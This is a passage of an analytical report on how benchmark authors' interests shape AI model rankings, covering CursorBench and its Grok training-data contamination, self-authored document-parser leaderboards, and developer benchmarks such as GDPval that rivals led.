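The tasks come from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, an essay on the benchmark's launch in March 2026, explains that Cursor records what its engineers ask a model to do and the code they finally submit. After some cleaning, the request becomes the task and the code becomes the reference answer. An AI agent grades the solutions so that more than one can count as correct. Cursor refreshes the tasks every two to three months.

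Real requests are often short and vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task in which the user pastes in an error report and adds only the word "fix". Another task tests whether the model notices when the user blames the wrong part of the program.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, gives a longer example. An engineer complains that a job ended with an error message even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The model gets the code and the logs, which contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in the tool that converts the code to an older version of the language. The bug makes an error from an earlier attempt reappear at the end.

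The median request in CursorBench is 390 characters long, about a third of the length in the tersest public benchmark Cursor used for comparison. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench.

### The rankings in 2026

The table shows the highest-scoring setting of each model. Cursor changed the tasks between versions, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

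| Date | Version | First place | Best Cursor or Grok model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3 | GPT-5.4, 63.9% | Composer 2, 61.3% |
| May | 3 | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.8% | Composer 2.5, 63.2% |
| July | 3.2 | Claude Fable 5, 70.5% | Grok 4.5, 66.7% |
| 21 August | 3.2 | Grok 4.6, 70.8% | Grok 4.6, 70.8% |
| Early November | 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 57.8% | Grok 4.7, 46.3% |
| 1 December | 4.1 | Gemini 4 Neon, 65.4% | Grok 4.7, 48.6% |

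Competitors led five of these six rankings, which would be unlikely if the test were rigged. But a bias could lift a model from eighth place to fourth without changing the list of winners. Grok 4.7 ranked eighth in December, and Cursor quotes its 48.6% score on the model's product page.

### A harness that one model trained in

Cursor runs the tasks in its own harness, the software its customers use. That is the right test for a customer choosing a model inside Cursor. It is a less fair test of which model is best at coding, because Composer 2 had been trained in that harness.

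Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a freely downloadable model from Moonshot AI, on code. It then had the model attempt many programming tasks with Cursor's tools, rewarding the better attempts and penalising clumsy tool use. It also trained the model to summarise its own progress when a session grew too long. Composer 2 had therefore been trained extensively with these tools before the benchmark, while competitors' models had to rely mainly on the instructions in the prompt.

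The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for Kimi K2.5 before this training and for Composer 2 after it, both in Cursor's harness:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 points |

The gain was largest on Cursor's own benchmark. That could be because the training tasks resembled CursorBench, or because Kimi K2.5 had more room to improve there. The last row shows the effect of the harness more clearly. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so the gain almost vanishes if each model uses its own developer's setup. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's figure is 50.8%, still almost 11 points below Composer 2's. The training improved the model's coding as well as its familiarity with Cursor's tools.

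Competitors' models can score much lower in an unfamiliar harness. OpenAI reported 77.3% for GPT-5.3 Codex on Terminal-Bench, while Cursor measured 64.8% in its own harness. Part of the gap came from three tasks that OpenAI's safety filters blocked and Cursor counted as failures. But GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, scored higher in Cursor's harness (59.6%) than Zhipu had reported (56.2%).

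In May the independent tester Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern with Composer 2.5 on its coding index, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's harness, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 with 65 in OpenAI's, both at high reasoning settings. But Composer 2.5 beat those two models when they ran in Cursor's harness, so its advantage there doesn't depend on Cursor writing the questions.

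The ranking on CursorBench also depended on the models' settings. At default settings, Cursor's Composer 2.5 led with 63.2%, ahead of Opus 4.7 at 61.6% and GPT-5.5 at 59.2%. At their highest settings, the two competitors overtook it with 64.8% and 64.3%. Defaults are a reasonable basis for comparison, since many customers probably never change them and the highest settings cost more, but they also favored Cursor's model. A benchmark's author can gain a similar advantage by tuning its own model but not its rivals'.

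### Cursor's code in Grok's training data

In June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It had trained the model jointly with Cursor.

Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of its launch chart, and on the leaderboard it marked the model's scores with an asterisk and repeated the explanation.

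Grok 4.5 could benefit without having seen any of the test questions. In the task about the job that reported a false error, a model new to Cursor's code has to find the part that handles repeated attempts and work out how it connects to everything else, while a model that trained on the code may already know. The advantage would be greater if the copy of the code dates from after the engineer's fix, because the training data would then include the solution. Cursor has described the copy only as "earlier" and says the exact effect is unclear.

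Competitors could hardly have made the same mistake, because Cursor's code is private, whereas any developer that collects text from the web may pick up a public benchmark by accident. As with Google's private FACTS items, keeping test items private doesn't prevent a leak inside the company that wrote them. In March, Cursor's researchers had written that taking tasks from real sessions avoided contamination completely.

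Outside tests suggest that CursorBench overstated Grok 4.5's performance relative to other models, though not by how much. Grok 4.5 trailed Fable 5 by 3.8 points on CursorBench. On DeepSWE 1.1, a coding test that uses a neutral harness, it trailed by 17 points (53% to 70%), according to the newsletter handyai's *Model Drop*. It led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.4 points on CursorBench but trailed it by about 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, it roughly tied with the best models.

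The leaked code is only one possible reason for these differences. Cursor also trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens (word fragments) of data about how people use its editor, which should help with Cursor-style requests even if no test material leaks. Cursor could isolate the effect of the code by comparing Grok's results on tasks from Cursor's codebase with those on tasks from other codebases, but the leaderboard gives only one combined score.

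### A lead of 0.3 points

Cursor said it had removed the code from the data for future models. On 21 August, a week after SpaceX completed the purchase, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.6 had the "#1 score" on CursorBench. Grok scored 70.8%, against 70.5% for Fable 5 and 70.0% for Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). Cursor warns on its leaderboard that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

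Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied how much luck contributes to first places like this one. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its author could have chosen, and by chance they suit some models better than others. The model in first place is likely to have had good luck as well as ability, so its score tends to overstate its ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

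To estimate its size, the researchers draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, allowing repeats, and see which model wins on that sample. They record how much higher the winner scores on the sample than on the full benchmark. After thousands of repetitions, they average these differences and scale the result down, because a small sample involves more luck than the full benchmark:

correction for first place = average difference × √(tasks in each sample ÷ tasks in the benchmark)

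The correction ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.3 points on 11 of them, and the two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The researchers tested the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The runner-up's score usually needs a correction too, so the lead shrinks by less than the winner's score does. The lead on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is closely comparable to Grok's. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the next scored 78.8%. Lowering the leaders' scores by 0.90 points and the third entry's by 0.60 cut the lead from 0.4 points to 0.1. In the repeated samples, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry 26.4%.

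Outsiders can't do this calculation for CursorBench, because the leaderboard doesn't show the number of tasks or the results on each one. They can still estimate how many tasks the test would need for a lead of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error. If Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 got different results on only one task in ten, the standard error of the lead would be roughly √(0.1 ÷ number of tasks), so the test would need about 44,000 tasks. Cursor runs each task several times, which reduces the effect of variation in a model's answers but not the effect of which tasks happen to be in the test.

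Grok 4.6 had effectively tied for first place. That was still a good result, especially at $2.81 per task, compared with $17.32 for Fable 5. The day before, 24/7 Wall St. had reported that Grok 4.6 also tied with Opus 5 at the top of Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, which Cursor doesn't run.

### New tasks and a new order

Version 4.0 of CursorBench introduced longer tasks, including investigations and large reorganisations of code. Every model that appears in both versions scored much lower on it, as the rankings published by Cursor show:

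| Model | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 70.8% | 41.4% | 29.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 41.7% | 25.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.9% | 41.3% | 23.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.5% | 34.1% | 27.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.1% | 35.9% | 25.2 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | 28.4 points |

The two models that Cursor helped to train lost the most points, and Grok 4.6 went from 0.8 points ahead of Opus 5 to 5.2 behind. One would expect this if their training had suited the old tasks particularly well. Grok 4.6 might also have retained some knowledge of the leaked code if SpaceX built it on top of Grok 4.5. But the new tasks may be harder for some models than for others. Sonnet 5, which has no such connection to Cursor, lost a larger share of its old score than Grok 4.6 did.

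For version 4.1, Cursor modified some of the tasks and gave the models more time. This modest revision raised Grok 4.6's score by 2.9 points and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 3.6, while Sonnet 5.5 lost 3.2 at its second-highest setting. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 had beaten Grok 4.7 by 48.4% to 46.3% on version 4.0, but Cursor lists Grok 4.7 ahead by 48.6% to 48.4% on version 4.1. More time is sensible for long tasks, and Gemini gained more from the revision than Grok did. Still, these changes in score are about ten times as large as the lead Musk had announced in August.

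### Results that outsiders can't check

Cursor has good reasons to keep its tasks private. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the public SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the official solutions from memory. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, although their scores are further apart on broader tests. Competitors' models can't memorise tasks they have never seen, and regular updates keep the test from becoming too easy.

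The drawback is that readers have to trust Cursor. An outsider can't check whether the grader treats all models alike or whether Cursor dropped tasks that its own model failed. Cursor's main evidence that the ranking is meaningful is a chart comparing CursorBench scores with data from real users, and those data are private too.

Other websites repeat the scores without testing them, so finding the same score on several sites doesn't independently confirm it. Epoch AI copies the scores from Cursor's leaderboard, and LLM Reference labels them as not independently reproducible.

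Cursor deserves credit for disclosing the problem with Grok 4.5, because outsiders could hardly have discovered it. For the same reason, they can't tell whether Cursor missed or didn't mention other leaks.

When Fable 5 set a new high on CursorBench, Anthropic called Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because Cursor offered every major developer's models alongside its own. Anthropic had an interest in praising a test that its model had just won, but the argument was reasonable. A company that sells many developers' models needs to know which ones work, and it loses less when a customer prefers a competitor's model than a company that sells only its own.

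SpaceX's purchase of Cursor weakened that argument. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). The company still offers other developers' models, and Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell promises to keep that choice.

The change of ownership has also affected which models appear in the ranking. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (late August 2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It proposed 12 November as the end date, and Ehsan writes that it reportedly extended access for the time being. But Cursor would not get new OpenAI models in the meantime, according to Techzine's *OpenAI withdraws models from Cursor following acquisition by SpaceX*.

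The only OpenAI model in the December ranking is GPT-5.6 Sol, at 40.9%. The newer GPT-6 Astra is missing. OpenAI decided to withhold its new models, but the omission helps Grok by leaving out one of its main competitors.

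## Document-reading leaderboards: ten authors who ranked their own products

Makers of document parsers, programs that turn scans and PDFs into usable text and tables, have done much better on their own tests than Cursor did on CursorBench, where competitors led most editions. Hashir Omer compared thirteen public leaderboards in *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium* (2026), a post on the blog of the document-software company Artifex. Ten included a product connected with the benchmark's author or sponsor. All ten products finished in the top three, and seven came first.

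| Benchmark | Author or sponsor | Its own product | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParseBench | LlamaIndex | LlamaParse Agentic | 1st |
| IDP Leaderboard | Nanonets | Nanonets OCR-3 | 1st |
| OpenDataLoader Bench | OpenDataLoader | OpenDataLoader (hybrid) | 1st |
| SCORE | Unstructured | Unstructured's parser | 1st |
| RealDocBench | Extend | Extend's parser | 1st |
| LongExtractionBench | Reducto (sponsor) | Reducto Deep Extract | 1st |
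| MORE | Tencent | HunyuanOCR | 1st |
| OmniDocBench | OpenDataLab | MinerU2.5-Pro | 2nd |
| olmOCR-Bench | Ai2 | olmOCR 2 | 3rd |
| MDPBench | Developers of MonkeyOCR | MonkeyOCRv2-B | 3rd |

Omer doesn't explain how he chose the thirteen, so the count can't show how often authors win in general. He also recorded the rankings on a single day, 1 September 2026. For SCORE and RealDocBench he reports one measure, and an author whose leaderboard has several measures has several chances to come first. Artifex also has an interest, because it has its own parser. Omer discloses this and expects that Artifex's parser would score near the top of any test the company published.

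### Checking three of the ten

Omer's figures broadly match those in the benchmarks' own publications. In *ParseBench*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) ranked LlamaParse Agentic first with 84.9%, while the best competitor, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 71.0%. All the researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, wrote olmOCR-Bench. In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) report a score of 82.4 for their model, behind Infinity-Parser at 82.5 and Chandra at 83.1. The margin of error is about one point, so the three are effectively tied.

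MinerU2.5-Pro, now second on OmniDocBench, was first in April 2026 with a score of 95.75, according to OpenDataLab's *OmniDocBench* page. According to Hugging Face's *OCR* list of models, Baidu released PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 a month later and reported a score of 96.33, which would explain the change. OmniDocBench and MinerU2.5-Pro share several authors, including Linke Ouyang, who is the lead author of *OmniDocBench* (2025) and helped develop MinerU2.5-Pro.

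### The same product on other people's tests

An organisation that can write a serious parsing benchmark usually knows the field well, so its product would probably beat the average on any test. It may also enter several versions, and Omer counts the best one. The chance of all ten authors finishing in the top three is therefore probably higher than it would be if each leaderboard listed twenty products in random order, which is about one in 170 million.

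A better comparison is how the same product does against the same competitors on other people's tests. The table shows five models that appear on three of the benchmarks. The scores from *MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cover only its digital pages, not its photographs of documents. Li, Lin and colleagues made none of the five models.

| Model | MORE | OmniDocBench | MDPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
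| HunyuanOCR | 92.42 | 89.95 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 91.61 | 92.91 | 90.4 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 87.96 | 94.18 | 87.6 |
| dots.ocr | 84.31 | 90.77 | 88.8 |
| MinerU2.5 | 48.85 | 93.04 | 61.9 |

Among the five, HunyuanOCR ranks first on Tencent's test, fourth on MDPBench and last on OmniDocBench. On the full OmniDocBench leaderboard, it was 15th of 28 in April, and Omer found it in 18th place by September.

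Language could explain part of the drop. MORE covers 149 languages and leaves out most English and Chinese documents, while OmniDocBench is mostly in those two languages. But MDPBench covers 17 languages, and HunyuanOCR also did poorly on it. HunyuanOCR may still be the best at rare languages, which MDPBench doesn't test. An outsider's benchmark of rare languages could settle that.

HunyuanOCR's lead on MORE also depends largely on one small task. *MORE* (2026) averages six tasks with equal weight, so 73 samples of computer code count as much as 8,221 samples of ordinary text. Gemini 3 scored higher on the ordinary text, with 95.4 to HunyuanOCR's 93.8. Without the code task, HunyuanOCR's overall lead would shrink from 0.8 points to 0.2. The paper discloses that all its authors work for Tencent. Its discussion of the results calls PaddleOCR-VL the runner-up, although its table puts Gemini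 3 second.

HunyuanOCR also helped to draft MORE's answer key for tables and catalogues, which human experts then corrected. If the experts missed a mistake in one of its drafts, HunyuanOCR could get credit for repeating it. But helping with the key doesn't guarantee a good score. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B helped to draft the answers for formulas and came last on formulas.

Omer contrasts olmOCR 2's third place on Ai2's benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, with its 21st place out of 22 on the table-extraction part of another test, PDF Parse Bench. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares an overall result with a result on tables alone. MDPBench allows a fairer comparison, since it shares eight models with olmOCR-Bench. Among these eight, olmOCR 2 ranks first on olmOCR-Bench, which is in English, and sixth on MDPBench's English pages. But it trails the best of them on those pages by only four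 points, and it ranks second across all 17 of MDPBench's languages. Ai2's benchmark may favor olmOCR 2, but probably not by much.

### Testing the problem one set out to solve

Omer lists four reasons why an author's product might do well without bad faith. One of them, that authors tend to test the skills they have worked on, could also explain Google's lead on FACTS. LlamaIndex published ParseBench after complaining in *OmniDocBench is Saturated, What's Next for OCR Benchmarks?* that high scores on OmniDocBench hid how much parsers still got wrong.

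More than nine-tenths of LlamaParse Agentic's lead over Gemini 3 Flash comes from three of ParseBench's five parts: charts, meaningful formatting such as struck-out prices, and tracing text back to its place on the page. Zhang and colleagues included these because earlier benchmarks had largely neglected them. LlamaParse Agentic leads by only 0.8 points on tables and 3.5 points on text accuracy, both of which earlier benchmarks covered.

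OmniDocBench's choice of languages similarly suits MinerU2.5. On MDPBench the model scored 78.4 in English and 72.9 in Chinese, but 1.3 in Arabic.

A product that is better at reading charts should also win on someone else's chart test. Whether charts should count for a fifth of the total score depends instead on what customers need. LlamaIndex could support that weighting with records of the errors customers had reported before it wrote the test.

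### Tuning one's own entry

An author knows the best settings for its own product and has little reason to look for a competitor's. Cursor's models had a similar advantage in Cursor's harness. For ParseBench, LlamaIndex ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning to keep their cost near one cent per page, while LlamaParse Agentic worked through several steps with specialised tools. The cost limit was reasonable, since LlamaParse Agentic itself cost about 1.2 cents per page.

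When Zhang and colleagues tried higher reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash gained about 4 points, GPT-5 Mini about 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 8. Gemini would still have trailed LlamaParse by about 10 points, so the low settings don't explain LlamaParse's first place.

Running every product at its default settings can also distort a ranking. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ParseBench-2*, LlamaIndex's successor to ParseBench, and noted that several products by default describe charts without extracting the data. Charts make up a sixth of the overall score, so a parser that scores zero on charts but could have scored 75 with another setting loses 12.5 points overall. LlamaParse led the best outside model, Claude Opus 5.5, by only 4.4 points (90.1 to 85.7). Opus didn't have this problem, but better settings might have moved some lower-ranked parsers up a long way.

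Someone other than the author could find out by running the test with settings chosen by each competitor. If the author's product still leads, unequal tuning isn't the reason. Ai2 did part of this by including scores that other developers had reported for their own models. Both models that beat olmOCR 2 had self-reported scores.

### Improving against one's own test

A benchmark's author can run it after every change to the product and keep the changes that raise the score. Ai2 went further and used olmOCR-Bench's scoring rules to train olmOCR 2. It had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate 2,186 document pages as web pages, then generated 30,381 checks from them, such as whether a sentence appears in the output or two table cells are in the right positions. During training, olmOCR 2 tried each page 28 times, and each attempt earned a reward equal to the share of checks it passed.

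Between February and October 2025, olmOCR's score rose by 14.2 points, from 68.2 to 82.4. The reward training and the averaging of six trained models added a combined 3.9 points. Most of the rest came from ordinary improvements, such as making the output less random (4.6 points) and matching the prompts to those used in training (3.0). These improvements should help with any document, although Ai2 measured them only on its own benchmark.

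MonkeyOCR improved even more on MDPBench, its developers' own test. Version 1.5 scored 65.0 in March 2026, ranking 15th of 23. By September, MonkeyOCRv2-B had reached 83.3 and third place. An outsider could run both versions on a different benchmark to separate general progress from fitting the product to one test. If the gain is much smaller there, part of the improvement is specific to MDPBench.

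An author can also change the test. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MinerU2.5-Pro*, introduced a new model and a new version of OmniDocBench in the same paper. The model came second on the old pages, scoring 96.12 to the leader's 96.19. It led by two points on 296 new, harder pages, which put it first overall. The new pages have nested tables, dense formulas and unusual layouts, and the researchers had given the same kinds of page more weight in the model's training data. They had a good reason, because other leading models also failed on such pages. Still, they had trained their model for the new emphasis before competitors knew about it.

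Competitors can catch up once a test is public. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* how Tencent collected training data aimed at its model's weaknesses. The new version scored 94.74 on OmniDocBench, almost five points more than its predecessor, and ranked fourth on the April leaderboard. A good result on someone else's benchmark can also come partly from training for that benchmark.

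### Tests that never appear

Authors may also decide not to publish a benchmark on which their own product does badly. Suppose twenty parser makers each write a test. Seven come first on their own test, three come second or third, and ten finish lower. If those ten never publish, the public sees only the other ten results, which match the pattern Omer found.

Nobody knows how many such tests exist. Some authors publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did with GDPval and MonkeyOCR's developers did when they launched MDPBench. MonkeyOCR started in 15th place, but Omer's count doesn't reflect this because he recorded its place after a newer version had reached the top three. Only a record of every test that authors began, including the ones they dropped, could show how much selective publication contributes to the authors' success.

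### Striking out the author's row

Omer advises readers of a leaderboard to ignore its author's own product and use the other scores. This removes the most doubtful score and still lets readers benefit from the author's work, which often includes collecting thousands of pages and running dozens of competing products. The advice works well if the author's choices affect only its own product's score.

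But an author can also design a test that hurts one competitor, a weakness that Omer acknowledges. Suppose Alder's main competitor, Birch, has a model that reads handwriting poorly, and Alder fills its test with handwritten leases. Even without Alder's row, Cedar now ranks above Birch, and a customer whose leases are all typed may wrongly choose Cedar.

MinerU2.5 and HunyuanOCR both seem to have real weaknesses, so their poor results on each other's home tests need not mean that either developer was targeting a competitor. MinerU2.5 came last on Tencent's test, and HunyuanOCR scored 82.69 on OpenDataLab's new pages after 92.45 on the old ones. Both also did poorly on MDPBench, whose authors make neither model. MinerU2.5 came 20th of 23 there, and HunyuanOCR trailed Gemini 3 by 18 points once photographs were included.

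Even an honest ranking of the remaining products depends on the author's choice of documents and scoring rule. PaddleOCR-VL beats Gemini 3 on OmniDocBench but loses to it on MORE and MDPBench, and neither model's maker wrote any of the three tests. In ParseBench-2, LlamaIndex set the penalties for different errors by its own judgement, but it also reports the errors it detected, so users can change the penalties without running the parsers again. Omer recommends that buyers test the products on a small, hand-checked sample of their own documents.

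## GDPval and other tests that rivals led

All ten benchmark authors in Omer's count of document-reading leaderboards finished in the top three on their own tests. But four of the largest AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, have each published a benchmark on which a competitor's model scored highest, and OpenAI has done so at least three times. These results are evidence against the view that developers write benchmarks simply to win them.

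### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do professional work on a computer. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, for a total of 44 occupations.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files, and the finished product the professional made. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band that shows every microphone and loudspeaker. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals reviewed each task at least three times. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

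OpenAI hired more people from the same occupations to grade the 220 public tasks. Each grader saw the request, the files and two or more pieces of work, and ranked the work without being told who or what had made it. Every model did each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons with the human professional's work.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. Graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as or better than the professional's. In a separate table, Patwardhan and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 a win rate of 39.0%. That rate excludes ties, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

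Several of OpenAI's choices hurt its own model's results. GPT-5 led on tasks that called for plain text, while Claude led on every other type of file, including slides, spreadsheets and PDFs. Many older benchmarks use only text, and if OpenAI had also used only text, GPT-5 might well have come first. OpenAI also ran Claude through Anthropic's app so that Claude could use a new feature for creating files.

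OpenAI could have narrowed the gap. Its researchers wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check the layout of its documents before submitting them, which raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. They reported this as a separate experiment and left the main ranking unchanged.

### What blind graders can still see

In blind grading, graders don't know whose work they are judging, so they can't favour a company because of its name. Human graders also avoid the self-preference that researchers found in judge models on HealthBench.

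A model's style can reveal its identity. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the wording or design. They warn that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Suppose graders have no real preference between Alder's work and a professional's, so Alder should win half the time. But in a fifth of comparisons, graders recognise Alder's style and, because they like the company, choose its work 70% of the time. Alder's win rate rises to 54%. Graders who dislike AI could have the opposite effect, and would most reduce the win rate of whichever model is easiest to recognise.

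Blind grading also can't separate appearance from substance. Claude did especially well at formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at following instructions and calculating correctly. Clients care about both, but a grader notices an ugly slide at once and may miss a wrong formula in a spreadsheet. If OpenAI had told graders to ignore appearance, GPT-5 might have ranked above Claude. Claude's lead therefore depends on the scoring rule, as a developer's lead on its own benchmark can.

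Pairs of graders gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. When OpenAI asked new graders to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings put GPT-5 ahead of the professional. This disagreement makes scores less precise, but it doesn't favour one company the way a biased judge model can.

A developer that writes a benchmark also learns things from the grading that its competitors don't. Graders wrote detailed reasons for their choices, and OpenAI used them to work out why each model lost. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. For example, over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which a new prompt eliminated. OpenAI publicly released the requests and reference files, but a competitor would not have learned from them what graders disliked about its own model.

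Human grading is also expensive. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model could take about 2,000 hours of professional time. OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader and offered it to the public as a standalone service. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for human graders. A competitor that used it would also be letting OpenAI's software grade its model, which blind human grading had avoided.

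### Two earlier OpenAI tests

An Anthropic model had also led an earlier OpenAI benchmark, SWE-Lancer, released in February 2025. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 real programming jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. A model's score is the total price of the jobs it completes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with about $403,000, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with about $380,000.

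PaperBench followed in April 2025 and tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published AI paper from scratch. Researchers who had written the original papers helped check the rubrics, according to the acknowledgements in *PaperBench* (2025). The judge was less independent because it was OpenAI's o3-mini. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), a later study that used a shorter version of the test, describes how the model marks each criterion as met or not met and then adds up the weighted results.

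Claude 3.5 Sonnet led OpenAI's main comparison with 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. OpenAI then tried a second harness, which didn't let models stop early and told them to work step by step. With it, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. OpenAI could have presented either ranking as the main result, and it chose the one that Claude led. A single first-place result reveals little about a benchmark, since the same tasks and rubrics produced both rankings.

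### Good results without first place

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), each model receives two matching requests, one written from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning perspective, and a grader compares the replies. The requests concern US politics, and each conversation is a single request and reply.

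Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the six models tested. The two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, according to the news story *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Claude, at 97% and 96%.

Anthropic checked Claude's grading by having GPT-5 grade replies to a sample of 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4, which had scored lowest. Anthropic's staff read the replies and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. That is a sensible reason to prefer Claude's verdicts, but Anthropic was deciding whether its own model or a competitor's had graded correctly. The two graders produced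 their verdicts in different ways, so Anthropic couldn't set exactly the same pass mark for both.

A score in the mid-90s would help Anthropic to reassure government buyers about political bias, whether it ranked first or fourth. Fortune (2025) noted that the company was promoting its neutrality while the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". An executive order required companies that sell chatbots to the government to keep them free of political bias, and Axios reported that guidance for government buyers was due on 20 November, a week after Anthropic published.

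Anthropic also defined the quality it was measuring. The company says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it trains Claude towards "political even-handedness" and evaluates it by the same standard. A critic who thinks a chatbot should decline political requests, or should sometimes say that one side is right, would want a different test. Training a model towards its developer's own definition should raise the model's score, even if a competitor ends up slightly ahead.

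### A filter that may have hurt Google

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in groups of four closely related ones. On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across a whole group and over repeated attempts.

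Rojas reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The test has only 136 groups, so each is worth about 0.7 points, and a few groups can separate two of the leading models.

Google had used adversarial filtering to choose the original question in each group. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were two Gemini models, two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One of the Gemini models, the small, cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, probably failed more questions than the larger models did.

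The test may therefore contain more questions that are hard for Gemini models than for OpenAI's. If Gemini 4 Neon shares some of its predecessors' weaknesses, the filter would have lowered its score slightly. Li found only a small effect of this kind, and the filter here was mild. OpenAI's models may simply be more reliable. But the example shows that a developer can lose on its own test partly because its choices biased the test against its own model.

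The exam could still be useful to Google. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Kaggle is offering $50,000 in prizes in a three-week public contest to find additional simple tasks that leading models fail. Every winning entry will show developers, including Google, a fault they can fix.

### What a loss can prove

Suppose Alder's model would score 60% on a fair test and Birch's would score 75%. Alder writes its own test, and its choice of questions adds 8 points to its model's score. Birch still wins, 75% to 68%. Because Alder published a result in which it lost, readers may conclude that the test is neutral, even though Alder's choice of questions cut Birch's lead from 15 points to 7.

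Birch's win shows that any bias towards Alder was too small to change who came first. It is also better evidence for Birch's model than a win on Birch's own test would be, because Alder had no reason to help Birch. The same goes for GDPval. If OpenAI's choices favoured GPT-5 overall, Claude's real lead was larger than the published one.

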